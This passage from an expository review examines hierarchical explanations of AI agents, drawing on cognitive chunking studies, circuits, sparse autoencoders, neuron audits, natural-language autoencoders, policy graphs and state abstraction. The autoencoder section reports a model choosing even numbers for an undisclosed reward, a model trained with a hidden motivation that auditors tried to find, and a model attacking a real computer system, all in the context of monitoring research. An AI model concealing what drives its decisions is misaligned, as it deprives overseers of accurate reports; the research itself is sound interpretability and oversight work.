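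A study with 20 participants partly fills this gap. It used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and a program named the sub-concepts. In 67.9% of answers, participants accepted the name as an example of the parent concept or as the same thing, compared with 4.0% for random words. The "same thing" answers accounted for 7.3 of the 67.9 percentage points, but a sub-concept identical to its parent adds no new level. Participants agreed that an image showed the named sub-concept in 54.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for random images. The method clearly finds real subkinds, but its labels are far from reliable.

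A follow-up paper, *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), added a further level, so that "apple" could divide into kinds such as "red apple". On computer-generated pictures of kitchens, the middle level scored 0.80 and the lowest 0.79. Across five datasets, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the model with one fewer level. Neither experiment tested whether the extra levels make a model easier to understand, and Hill and colleagues suggest a user study of how the added levels affect mental load.

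### How people divide up behaviour

People seem to use hierarchies without prompting. Simon observed that someone asked to draw a face will usually outline it first, then add the eyes and mouth, then the pupils and lashes. *The shape of action* (Hard, Recchia and Tversky, 2011) describes similar behaviour when people list what happens in a restaurant. They mention being seated, looking at the menu and ordering, and can divide each of these further.

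Psychologists study this by asking people to watch a film twice, marking the largest natural units of activity in one viewing and the smallest in the other. The small units tend to cluster inside the large ones. The instructions ask for two sizes of unit, so the finding is that their boundaries align, not that two levels exist. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* reports the same alignment when one group of viewers marks the large units and another marks the small ones, so it doesn't depend on viewers remembering their earlier answers.

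In *IBES*, which presents a tool for writing instructions, people divided a scenario with a notebook into an average of 4.6 large units and 12.0 small ones, and a scenario with a pump into 6.1 and 18.1. The branching is therefore narrow, with about three small units in each large one.

Kurby and Zacks examined whether the boundaries follow the goals of the person in the film. They analysed data from 32 younger adults (average age 19) and 31 older adults (average age 77) who watched films of people putting up a tent, planting window boxes and doing laundry. The researchers had coded each film at three levels: basic actions, such as picking up the detergent; subgoals, such as putting detergent in one washing machine; and larger goals, such as putting it in all the machines. On average, a film had 102 basic actions, 30 subgoals and 8 larger goals.

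When participants were marking large units, the odds of a boundary were about eight times as high in a second in which the actor completed a larger goal. Completing a minor basic action lowered the odds by 30%. When participants were marking small units, completing a goal at any level raised the odds. Participants also mentioned basic actions more often when describing small units. This is good evidence that people understand everyday activity through goals and subgoals, though the actors were human and the activities familiar. The behavior of an agent that pursues its goals in unfamiliar ways may be harder to divide into units.

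Learning to use a hierarchical policy takes longer than recognising a familiar one. Li and Collins (2025) tested 1,026 students on a game with two nested treasure chests. The outer chest was gold or silver and the inner one red or blue, and players had to find the right key for each from a set of four. The right key for the inner chest depended on the colours of both chests.

Players' early mistakes came mostly from ignoring one of the colours, especially the outer one. A mathematical model that began with such simplified policies and gradually shifted to the full one fitted their choices better than a model that assumed the full structure from the start. According to the better-fitting model, people may need about 100 rounds to learn the structure completely. These results come mainly from the 591 best performers, who learned by trial and error with no explanation to read.

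Li and Collins had expected players to use the outer chest to select a rule for the inner one. The choices fitted better with players starting from the inner chest in front of them and then thinking back to the outer one. People using an explanation may likewise start from the situation at hand and then look for the relevant goal, so a description that they can only start reading from the top may not suit them.

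### The argument and its premises

The case for hierarchical representations combines these findings about people with Simon's account of complex systems:

1. People can attend to only a few units at once.
2. An agent's behaviour divides into nearly independent parts.
3. The levels of the description agree with one another.
4. Readers can find the level that their question needs.

Therefore, a hierarchy can be short at each level and accurate overall.

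*Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity in a prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia circuit* describes two schools of thought about what limits working memory. One holds that memory has a fixed number of slots, around four. The other holds that items share a limited resource, so people can store any number of them but remember each less precisely as the number grows. On the second theory there is no safe number of units per level, but the argument for hierarchy doesn't depend on one, because adding units makes a level harder to remember on either theory.

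A more serious difficulty is that grouping doesn't always help. In *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Chen and Cowan asked people to remember single words or pairs of words they had already learned. When people couldn't rehearse, they recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a word or a pair. But when they could rehearse and had to repeat a list in its exact order, they did about equally well on eight single words and four pairs. Grouping may therefore do little to help someone memorise an exact sequence of actions. Readers of a written explanation rarely need to do this, since they can look back at the page, but named groups can slow them down, as happened in the experiments with alien rules. Layout may reduce this delay. Gilchrist (2015), in *How should we measure chunks?*, points out that people form chunks from things that look alike or are close together as well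 as from prior knowledge.

The claim that behaviour divides into nearly independent parts is less secure. Simon acknowledged that nearly decomposable systems are very rare among conceivable systems, but he argued that they are common in nature because complex things form faster from stable parts. He gave the example of two watchmakers who make watches with 1,000 parts each. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted. If the chance of interruption is 1% each time a part is added, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long.

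Simon applied the same reasoning to problem-solving. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each has 100¹⁰ combinations, but if each dial clicks at its correct setting, a thief needs only about 500 attempts. Similarly, an agent rewarded for partial progress might learn separate skills, but the argument gives less reason to expect this from an agent rewarded only at the end.

Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's essay, calls the assumption of near decomposability "a little optimistic". Real systems have connections that cut across the hierarchy, and because these are nonlinear, their effects are hard to predict. Simon also suggested that the world may look hierarchical partly because people fail to notice or understand the parts that aren't.

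The best reply is that engineers can test the assumption for a particular agent. Suppose the robot breaks off either errand to recharge when its battery runs low. A slow outward trip then makes a recharge on the way back more likely, so the errands are connected. But only the remaining charge carries over, so a description can still treat the errands separately if it includes the charge. If the robot instead avoided every cell where someone had blocked it on the way out, the return errand would depend on details of the outward one, and describing them separately would leave out part of the policy.

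Even when the parts are nearly independent, the levels of a description can contradict each other, for instance if someone writes the summary and the details separately. Simon also notes that an outline has no place for relations between details under different headings, so these are likely to be left out. An engineer can use the consistency condition to test for such errors by starting the agent in many states, letting it act, and comparing the result with the high-level prediction. The comparison must use the agent itself, because two levels can agree with each other while both are wrong. For example, if the hierarchical concept embedding model mistakenly marks "onions" as present, it also marks "vegetables" as present, even in a picture with neither.

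Finding the right level is also harder for some readers than for others. In Kurby and Zacks's study, older adults' boundaries followed the larger goals less closely than younger adults' did. The early mistakes in the treasure-chest game suggest that people can also settle on a simple rule without realising that it depends on something else. Letting readers open the details step by step may help, as it did in the user study of training-data explanations, but only if they have a reason to open them. Experiments with hierarchical explanations can test whether readers make good use of levels in practice.

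### One exception in 50 states

The robot shows what the argument can achieve when its premises hold. At the top level, the description consists of two rules:

- Without the parcel, move closer to it and pick it up.
- With the parcel, move closer to the drop-off and put it down, with one exception.

The level below contains the exception:

- At the centre with the parcel, step away from the drop-off and go round.

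The rule for fetching covers 25 states, the rule for returning covers 24, and the exception covers the remaining one. These three lines match the policy in all 50 states, if either step counts as a match when two are equally short. A reader who needs the exact step can go down another level to the full table.

If someone deletes the words "with one exception" and leaves the detour as one row in the table below, the complete document still contains every action the robot takes. But the supervisor has no reason to read past the two rules, and readers who stop there have only the original summary, which contains an error they can't see.

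| What the supervisor reads | Lines read | Detour found? |
|---|---|---|
| Two rules with the flag, then the exception | 3 | yes |
| Two rules without the flag | 2 | no |
| Two rules without the flag, then the whole table | 52 | yes |

Without the flag, the supervisor has to choose between a short description that omits the detour and an accurate one that is longer than the original table. "Accurate overall" is an ambiguous standard because any summary meets it if someone attaches the full table, but the supervisor benefits only if the part they read is accurate or directs them to the part that is. A supervisor who already knows how long deliveries take could tell that the rules leave something out but couldn't tell where the omission is.

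The missing flag also misleads because of how people read short descriptions. Simon explains that a description can be brief if its language lets absent things go unmentioned. For example, Old Mother Hubbard could report that her cupboard was bare without listing everything it might have contained. Readers who rely on this convention will assume that a rule with no stated exceptions has none.

Someone has to find an exception before they can flag it, which is easy with 50 states and much harder with millions. Listing many exceptions would make the top level long again, so the flag has to summarise them, and the choice of unit affects how important they look. "Differs in 1 state out of 50" would make the detour look negligible, while "affects every delivery" would prompt the supervisor to check it immediately.

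## The criteria applied to the inside of a neural network

An engineer can find the robot's exceptions by watching what it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to describe the computation inside a network. Researchers in this field have written versions of faithfulness and compactness as formulas, and they often train a program to score well on them. If a formula differs from what a reader needs, the trained program tends to score well without fully meeting that need.

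### Circuits

GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 with 144 attention heads, components that carry information from one word of a text to another. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to a circuit (the part of the network that performs the task) of 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads suppress the repeated name, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

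To judge the circuit, they measured F, the score that the network gives the right name minus the score it gives the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. They tested a part of the network by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output. With M for the whole network and C for the circuit, the three criteria were

- faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small
- completeness: |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| is small for every group K of heads in C
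- minimality: for each head v in C, there is some K for which |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)| is large

The whole network scored 3.56 and the circuit fell short by 0.46, so it reproduced 87% of the effect.

Completeness matters because the network has backup heads. When Wang and colleagues switched off the name movers, other heads took over. A circuit without these backups could be quite faithful, but it would wrongly predict that the network fails without the name movers. The published circuit includes backups and matched the network for most of the groups of heads they removed, but a deliberate search found groups whose removal made the two differ widely.

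The backups also explain the odd definition of minimality. Removing one name mover may change little while other heads can perform its function, so the test lets researchers remove those heads first. All 26 heads passed this test.

F is an average, so a circuit could match the network's F and still differ from the network on individual sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured GPT-2 small's accuracy on this task at 79.7%. The three scores also test only which heads belong in the circuit, not whether a label such as "name mover" describes a head correctly. Readers who look only at the seven classes rely on those labels being correct.

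### Sparse autoencoders

Attention heads are convenient units to study because engineers built them into the design. Neurons, the simple units that do much of the remaining computation, looked less promising. In one well-known case, a single neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and therefore stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons.

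Sparse autoencoders, which Hill and colleagues used to find sub-concepts, try to recover these patterns. The autoencoder has a dictionary of features, each with a direction dᵢ, which is a list of numbers of length 1. It describes the network's activity x by giving each feature a strength fᵢ of zero or more, then rebuilds the activity as x̂ = Σ fᵢ·dᵢ. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ

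The first term is the error in rebuilding the activity, so it measures one kind of faithfulness. The second term encourages sparsity by pushing most strengths to zero, and λ sets its weight. The formula has no term for concept alignment, so people or language models have to name the features afterwards, usually by looking at the inputs that activate them.

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde and Pearce, 2024) argues that sparsity is a poor measure of compactness because it favours enormous dictionaries of very specific features. In the delivery robot's network, one dictionary might have a feature for each of the 50 states, with one active at a time. Another might have five features for columns, five for rows and two for whether the robot has the parcel, with three active at a time. The first dictionary is sparser, but identifying a state takes the same number of bits with either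 (log₂ 50 = log₂ 5 + log₂ 5 + log₂ 2 ≈ 5.6), and the second needs only 12 entries instead of 50. The second therefore has the shorter description length, provided that the network's activity really is a sum of these three contributions.

Most people would find the second dictionary easier too, since they can learn what "column 3" means once and apply it everywhere. A reader can understand each feature separately, a property that Ayonrinde and Pearce call "independent additivity" and treat as a requirement in its own right. When they trained autoencoders on handwritten digits, features for substantial line segments gave shorter descriptions than memorised whole digits or tiny fragments.

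### How sparsity breaks a hierarchy

Sparsity does more damage when one concept is a kind of another. Suppose the robot's network represents "carrying a parcel" and "the parcel is heavy" as perpendicular vectors of length 1. An accurate dictionary would have a "parcel" feature and a "heavy" feature, and both would be active when the robot carries a heavy parcel.

Training can reduce the sparsity penalty by tilting the direction of the "heavy" feature until it also includes the parcel. The "parcel" feature can then switch off whenever the parcel is heavy. This is called feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for a general feature and a more specific one, the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, while the activity is still rebuilt perfectly. The table shows the effect for a heavy parcel.

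| Absorption | Strength of "parcel" | Strength of "heavy" | Sparsity penalty (before multiplying by λ) | Rebuilding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Half | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 0 |
| Full | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

After full absorption, the feature labelled "parcel" is active only for light parcels. A supervisor watching this feature would conclude that the robot had put its load down each time it picked up a heavy parcel. The label looks right on every example that activates the feature, so to find the problem, someone has to look for parcels that don't activate it.

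Both terms of the formula stay the same or improve, but the representation becomes less true and loses a level of its hierarchy. Description length suggests where the formula goes wrong. Once a description has mentioned a heavy parcel, it takes no more bits to say that there is a parcel, so a code that used the hierarchy would save no bits by dropping the general feature. Ayonrinde and Pearce also think their approach points towards hierarchical autoencoders.

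One remedy already in use is nesting the dictionaries. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains several dictionaries of increasing size at once, each containing all the smaller ones. Each dictionary has to rebuild the activity by itself. Suppose the smallest contains "parcel" but not "heavy". If "parcel" stays on for a heavy parcel, the small dictionary misses only the heaviness, a squared error of 1. If "parcel" switches off, the small dictionary misses both, and the error is 2. Full absorption still reduces the sparsity penalty by 0.59λ, but it now adds 1 to the error, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7.

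According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nested autoencoders tend to be the best or nearly the best at isolating a named concept in a few features, removing a chosen concept and removing misleading correlations. They also do as well or better as the dictionary grows. But they don't reliably find the same features when researchers repeat the training or change the sparsity. Nesting also puts general features before specific ones without recording which specific features belong to which general ones, so a reader still has to work out, for example, that "heavy" is a kind of "parcel".

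### Splitting up the parameters

Autoencoders describe a network's activity. Parameter decomposition divides up the network itself, meaning the adjustable numbers that training set. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) writes these numbers as a sum of components,

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

and trains the components for three properties. They must add up to the original numbers (faithfulness). The few components that matter most for an input must give the same output as the whole network (minimality). And each component should involve as little of the network's machinery as possible (simplicity).

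All three criteria are necessary. If the robot's small network of 166 numbers were treated as a single component, it would add up correctly and no input would need more than one component, but that component would be as hard to understand as the network. If the network were split into 166 components of one number each, every component would be simple, but most inputs would need a great many of them.

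"Faithfulness" here means only that the components add up to the network's parameters, which is a much weaker claim than saying they describe how the network works. Two components could contain large errors that cancel out. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) keeps the same definition, but *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds a fourth criterion, mechanistic faithfulness. It requires that any set of components that includes the important ones be enough to compute the output. If three of ten components matter for an input, the other seven can be on or off in 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and the network must still compute the output in all of them. Two components with cancelling errors would fail this test when one was on and the other off. Like completeness in the work on GPT-2 small, this criterion rules out explanations that hold only while everything else stays the same.

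### The return to neurons

Each of these methods replaces the network's own units with learned ones, which must then be shown to be faithful. In 2026, several researchers argued that replacing the units was often unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders. The claim reached a much wider audience in October through *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata (2026), a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire.

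A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats the two as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of a language model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its loosest measure. Cammarata attributes most of the difference to better tools and newer model designs.

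The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this spread to related text "recursive generalization" and rightly regards it as orderly. But the neuron still matches no concept that a reader already has, and the most natural way to explain it is to describe how it developed.

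Cammarata's results for image models are more directly relevant to hierarchy. In versions of one network that differed 300-fold in size, the small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If this holds generally, a network's size determines how much detail its neurons represent. A reader who wants a coarser description would have to group the neurons.

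Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provided firmer evidence from a different model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using only a neuron's description, a judge could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is an easy comparison. In a harder test, estimates of a neuron's activity made from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. This test covered strong activations, and the descriptions became less precise as activations got weaker.

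A good representation of a neuron needs to cover both what activates it and what it contributes to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines both. One neuron in the paper responds to text about a password-cracking program and to text about the Gospels. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper in one and the evangelist in the other. The automated description of the neuron's inputs doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

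Readable units do not guarantee a compact description, however. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, reports how many neurons 23 models need for each token (a word or part of a word) if the loss may rise by 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. The number is the better measure of compactness because it reflects how much a person would have to read. A full list of active neurons is therefore too long to work as an explanation, however clear each entry is.

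A network's connections are also hard to understand. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still regard neurons as mixtures of features, and they argue that even perfect features would not make the connections readable. Some connections between features are large but useless or harmful, because the features share a limited number of channels. A diagram of the strongest connections could therefore include some that play no part in the behaviour. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

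### Translating activity into text

By the end of 2026, two leading teams had stopped making a complete account their main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Full decomposition had proved difficult, and the team needed to answer questions about particular incidents, such as what a model was "thinking" when it attacked a real computer system. The representation used to answer such a question must be accurate, but it can leave out most of the network.

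Lindsey considers the translation of internal activity into text more tractable. The main method comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It replaces the dictionary of features with ordinary English. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, turns the activity h at one token into a few paragraphs of text. A second copy, the reconstructor, turns the text back into activity ĥ. Training rewards the pair for a small error ‖h − ĥ‖², and the usual score is

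1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activity)

Guessing the average activity every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The published versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The text translated from a model's activity has some causal connection to what the model does. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but told it that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the translated text. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text, converted the original and edited versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so the text seems to have captured something the model used in its decision.

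In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), translation also helped auditors identify a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, auditors with the translations succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

The text is easy to read but often wrong. It includes invented quotations and names, such as a king the input never mentions, although the general theme is usually right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even though reconstruction improved. They therefore trust themes more than details, and trust a claim more if it recurs at several tokens.

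Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is the criterion itself. Reconstruction tests whether the text contains enough information to identify the activity, and a false sentence can contain enough. If the verbalizer wrote "the robot is lost" always and only when the robot stood at the centre of the grid with the parcel, the reconstructor could rebuild the activity perfectly even though the robot wasn't lost.

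Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the text and translating it into French. Neither change affected reconstruction much, so the information is in the meaning of the words, not their exact choice. But a paraphrase of a false claim, such as "the robot has lost its way", is still false. The flat rate of false claims also supports Šekrst and Geld, because scores on a good test of truth should have improved along with the accuracy of the claims.

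*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested another suspicion, that the verbalizer merely guesses from the surrounding text. The test gave the same text to three copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. The verbalizer gave a different answer for each copy, so it must have been using the copies' activity, although this doesn't show that every sentence it writes is true.

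Anthropic already uses such translations in its monitoring, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. They also aren't compact, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens about each token it reads. A full translation of an agent's internal activity during a long task would be hundreds of times longer than the record of the task.

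## Grouping an agent's situations and actions into larger units

Researchers can also shorten the description of what the agent does, without examining the network's internals. They can group situations in which the agent behaves alike, or group sequences of actions that serve one goal. The delivery robot's two-rule summary does both. For agents trained by reinforcement learning, programs can now do some of this grouping automatically.

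### Policy graphs

In a policy graph, each node is a group of states, and each arrow shows an action, the group it leads to and the probability of getting there. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build such graphs from three things that training usually leaves behind: the policy, a record of past steps, and a value function V(s), which estimates the total reward the agent will collect from state s onwards. Their method has four steps:

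1. Discard every recorded step in which the current policy would act differently, and group the remaining states by action.
2. In each group, calculate the importance of every yes-or-no feature.
3. Split the group that has the most important feature into a "yes" group and a "no" group. Repeat until no feature's importance exceeds a chosen limit.
4. Count how often the agent moves from each group to each other group.

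The importance of a feature is the size of

(V₀ − V₁)·√(p₀·p₁)

where V₀ and V₁ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group that these states make up.

Suppose the robot loses one point per action, always goes right and then up to fetch the parcel, and also steps right when it turns away at the centre. The "right" group then contains 20 fetching states, with an average of 16.5 actions to go, and the centre state with the parcel, with 7 to go. If each state appears equally often in the record, the importance of "carrying" is 9.5 × √(20/21 × 1/21), or about 2. With a limit of 1, the method would give the detour its own node, which the two-rule summary did not do. But the method would not separate a mistake from sensible states that had the same action and value.

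Topin and Veloso tested the method on an artificial manufacturing task, in which an agent makes items that are ingredients for other items. A state is the list of items the agent has, so 15 items give 32,768 possible states. The graph correctly classified features as important or unimportant over 93% of the time when the record covered only 10% of the states, and 98.7% of the time when it covered 80%.

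The graph also predicted the agent's later actions, and was consistently correct when each action had only one possible outcome. When ingredients could survive by chance, accuracy fell steadily with each further step, because the graph gives every state in a group the same average chance of moving to the next group and small errors add up. Comparing these predictions with the agent's actions is a practical test of the consistency condition, which requires that the high-level step lead to the same group as the detailed steps.

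The graphs were also compact. When Topin and Veloso increased the number of states from 32 to about a billion, the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. However, they generated tasks that took about two actions per item, so the largest took only about 60 actions. A policy with many unrelated exceptions would need a larger graph. The features, such as "has item 3", were readable from the start, so the experiment didn't test concept alignment. Topin and Veloso announced a user study but reported no results from people.

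### Splitting by action, value and change

A policy graph can also come from a decision tree. *TripleTree* (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) builds a tree using only a record of states, actions and rewards. Each split compares one feature with a threshold, for example whether a vehicle's speed is at least 0.045. Earlier trees for explaining agents usually predicted only the next action. TripleTree groups states that are alike in their action, their value, and how the state changes from one step to the next.

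For each respect, the program calculates how much a possible split reduces the spread within groups:

gain = spread before − (n₀·spread₀ + n₁·spread₁) / n

Here n is the number of recorded steps in the group, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers in its two parts. Spread is the variance for numerical quantities. For actions chosen from a list, it is the probability that two steps picked at random have different actions. The program then combines the three gains into a score for the split:

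score = θ₁·(gain in action / A) + θ₂·(gain in value / V) + θ₃·(gain in change / D)

A, V and D are the spreads in the whole record, and they put the gains on the same scale. The weights θ set how much each gain matters. Suppose one split would remove 40% of the spread in action (A) and 10% of each of V and D, while a second would remove 10% of A, 60% of V and 20% of D. With equal weights of one-third, the second split scores higher, at 0.30 against 0.20, but if only actions count, the first scores higher, at 0.40 against 0.10.

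The final groups are the tree's leaves. Each leaf stores a predicted action, value and change, and the probabilities of moving to other leaves, so the tree is also a policy graph.

Bewley and Lawry first explained agents driving on a straight road with a wall at each end. As the trees grew to as many as 200 leaves, those that weighted actions, changes and value equally came to predict actions and changes almost as well as trees built to predict only one of them. They lagged further behind trees built only to predict value, because value often varied within regions where the action stayed the same. Splitting such a region helps a reader predict how well the agent will do, but not what it will do. After comparing 21 sets of weights, Bewley and Lawry recommended 0.6 for value and 0.2 each for actions and changes on this task.

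They then used 100,000 recorded steps and a tree with 450 leaves to explain a neural network that lands a simulated spacecraft. The tree's errors stayed well above zero, but plots made from it showed that the agent landed better from the left than from the right, even though the task is symmetrical. From the right, it took a wider path, sometimes missed the landing zone and had to shuffle along the ground.

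A supervisor wants to find this kind of fault, but the plots showed it by averaging over many leaves. Nobody could take in a list of 450 leaves, and even the road, with only two features, needed up to 200. A reader can still get a short answer about one decision, such as which change in speed would reverse the acceleration.

The tree's upper levels are only the program's first few splits. A split such as "speed below 0.02" may reduce spread without describing a kind of situation that anyone would recognise. Bewley and Lawry report no experiment with readers.

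### Attributing goals to an agent

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) adds goals to a policy graph. The user chooses the yes-or-no statements that describe each state and lists the goals the agent might have. Each goal consists of a situation and an action. In the cooking game Overcooked, for example, "deliver soup" means interacting with the serving counter while holding soup.

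The program counts how often the agent moves between the described states. It then calculates the probability that the agent will achieve a goal from state s:

I(s) = Σ P(path)·P(goal action at the end of the path)

The sum covers every path from s to a situation in which the agent can achieve the goal. The user also sets a commitment threshold C, and the program attributes the goal to the agent only in states where I(s) is at least C. Two scores follow, both summed over those states:

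attribution = Σ P(s)

fulfilment = Σ P(s)·I(s) / Σ P(s)

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure interpretability by attribution, the share of the time that the agent has an attributable goal. They measure reliability by fulfilment, the probability that the agent achieves a goal once the program has attributed it.

To see how the threshold works, suppose that people sometimes call the delivery robot away. It spends 40% of its time carrying the parcel on a clear floor, where its chance of completing the delivery is 0.95, and 20% carrying it through a crowd, where the chance is 0.7. It spends another 30% fetching the parcel, when the chance is 0.4, and 10% charging, when the chance is 0.1.

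| Threshold C | Delivery goal attributed | Goal fulfilled once attributed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% of the time | 95% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 87% |
| 0.3 | 90% | 71% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 65% |

A lower threshold explains more of the robot's time but makes each explanation less reliable.

In Overcooked, two agents share a kitchen and deliver onion soup. With a threshold of 0.5, one agent had an attributable goal 77% of the time, and its fulfilment score was 91%. In another kitchen, agents that specialised in delivering soup had an attributable goal only about 15% of the time, because they appeared idle for most of it. An agent that acted at random also had a high fulfilment score, but only in states that made up less than 0.1% of its time, so a high score on one measure means little without the other.

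Good attribution and fulfilment scores don't guarantee that a graph is faithful to the agent. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built a copy of the agent that chose its actions using only the graph's probabilities, and compared its points with the original's. In one kitchen, the original earned 108 points with its partner and the copy earned none. Once the graph recorded the partner's direction, the copy did as well as the original, yet the attribution and fulfilment scores hardly changed. This is probably because both scores are calculated from the graph's own probabilities, so they can't measure what the graph leaves out.

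Scoring a description by the average uncertainty it leaves about an agent's action can also favour one that loses the best policy. In an example with a traffic light, an agent earns a reward for going up on green, which appears only 5% of the time. A description that separates green from the other colours preserves the best policy, but one that separates red from the others scores better, even though it loses that policy, because it leaves less uncertainty on average. The robot's detour raises the same problem.

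The method's most useful output may be a plot of where its explanations fail, because it shows readers which moments need a closer look. In one episode, the method could not attribute a goal to an agent for about 80 steps. The agent was waiting for its partner to pass a plate. Later, while already holding soup, it kept trying to pick up an onion from the counter.

Users have a good chance of understanding the terms because they choose them. But the program can only confirm or reject goals that somebody has listed, and a user who expects sensible behaviour may not list the goal that explains a fault. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues don't report a test with people.

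### When merging states is safe

Merging states always discards differences between them, but some differences have no effect on which action is best. In a wide, empty hallway, an agent heading for the far end needs to know how far along it is but not how close it is to either wall. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) calculates how much reward an agent can lose by treating similar states as one.

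The calculation uses Q*(s,a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a number below 1, so distant rewards count for less. Suppose we merge states only if, for every action, their Q* values differ by at most ε, and no single reward exceeds 1. The policy that is best for the merged states then loses at most

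2ε / (1 − γ)²

The proof starts from the fact that merging changes the apparent value of any action by at most ε/(1 − γ). When an agent compares two actions, one may look too good by this amount and the other too bad, so a single choice loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. The agent may repeat such mistakes at every step, which multiplies the bound by 1/(1 − γ) and gives a total loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

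If ε is 0, merging doesn't reduce the agent's score. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the agent loses at most 2 points out of a possible 10. If ε is still 0.01 but γ is 0.99, the limit on the loss is 200 points. The highest possible score is then only 100, so the limit doesn't rule out any loss.

Merging states that share only a best action is riskier. A table of the groups can still record the best policy, since each group has one best action. But Abel reports that an agent that plans as if each group were a single state may arrive at a worse policy.

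These results concern the best possible decisions, but an explanation has to describe the decisions an agent actually makes. When the robot is carrying the parcel, its centre state has the same Q* values as two other states four steps from the drop-off, one up and to the left and one down and to the right. Merging the three is safe for planning but hides the robot's detour. To explain a flawed agent, we should group states by the agent's own actions and value, as policy graphs and TripleTree do.

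According to the theory, merging all 25 states with the parcel, as the two-rule summary does, is safe only if "move closer to the drop-off" counts as an action. If the actions are compass directions, no one direction is right in all 25 states.

### Skills

A skill, or option, is a stretch of behaviour that a higher-level policy can choose as if it were one action. It consists of a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow while it is active, and a condition for ending. The robot's "fetch" skill can start whenever the robot has no parcel, and ends when it picks one up. If the robot also has a skill for returning, a delivery takes two choices instead of 20.

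Engineers can specify the skills, or let the agent discover them during training. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) describes two common problems with discovery. Skills often overlap, so that several do much the same thing, or they collapse, so that the agent uses only one. If one skill performed the robot's whole delivery, the top level would show "skill 1" from beginning to end and give a reader no information, even though the agent was designed to be hierarchical.

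Researchers originally introduced hierarchies of skills largely to help agents learn and plan. Even well-separated skills are not enough to make an agent understandable. A neural network often chooses among them, so a person can see which skill is active but not why.

### Behaviour clusters in multi-agent records

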